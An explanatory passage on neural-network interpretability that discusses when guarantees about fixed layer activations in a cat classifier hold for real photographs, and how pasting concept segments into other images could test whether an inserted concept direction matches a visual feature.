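Every photograph produces a set of activations, but most possible sets of activations aren't produced by any photograph. What a result about activations implies for images therefore depends on the kind of result.

If a set of activations ensures the prediction "cat" whatever values the other activations take, it ensures "cat" for every image that produces that set. But when 354 of 512 activations are fixed, perhaps only the original photograph and near copies of it produce them. The guarantee would then be almost as uninformative as saying that the complete image is sufficient.

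A concept that doesn't guarantee the prediction in the layer may still guarantee it for all real pictures. In the cat example, whiskers alone fail in the layer because the snout activation could rise to 1. But if no real picture with such a strong whisker response has a snout activation above 0.5, the smallest lead among real pictures is at least 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6, so whiskers are always enough in those pictures.

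A successful insertion doesn't carry over to real pictures either. Pointed ears give a lead of 1.6 when the other two activations are zero. But if every real picture with pointed ears has a snout activation of at least 0.4, that combination never occurs, and the lead falls to −0.8 whenever the whisker activation is zero.

An experimenter could test for this by finding photographs whose activations along the inserted concept are close to the tested value and checking how the network classifies them. These photographs are unedited, but their other contents may still be responsible for the prediction. To separate the concept's effect from theirs, the experimenter could paste a segment showing the concept into photographs of other classes, then compare the resulting predictions and activations with those in the insertion test. If the pasted segment raises the concept's activation to the inserted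 strength and the prediction still doesn't change, the other activations are outweighing it. If the concept's activation barely rises, the direction inside the network doesn't correspond to the feature in the picture, so the insertion test did not test that feature.
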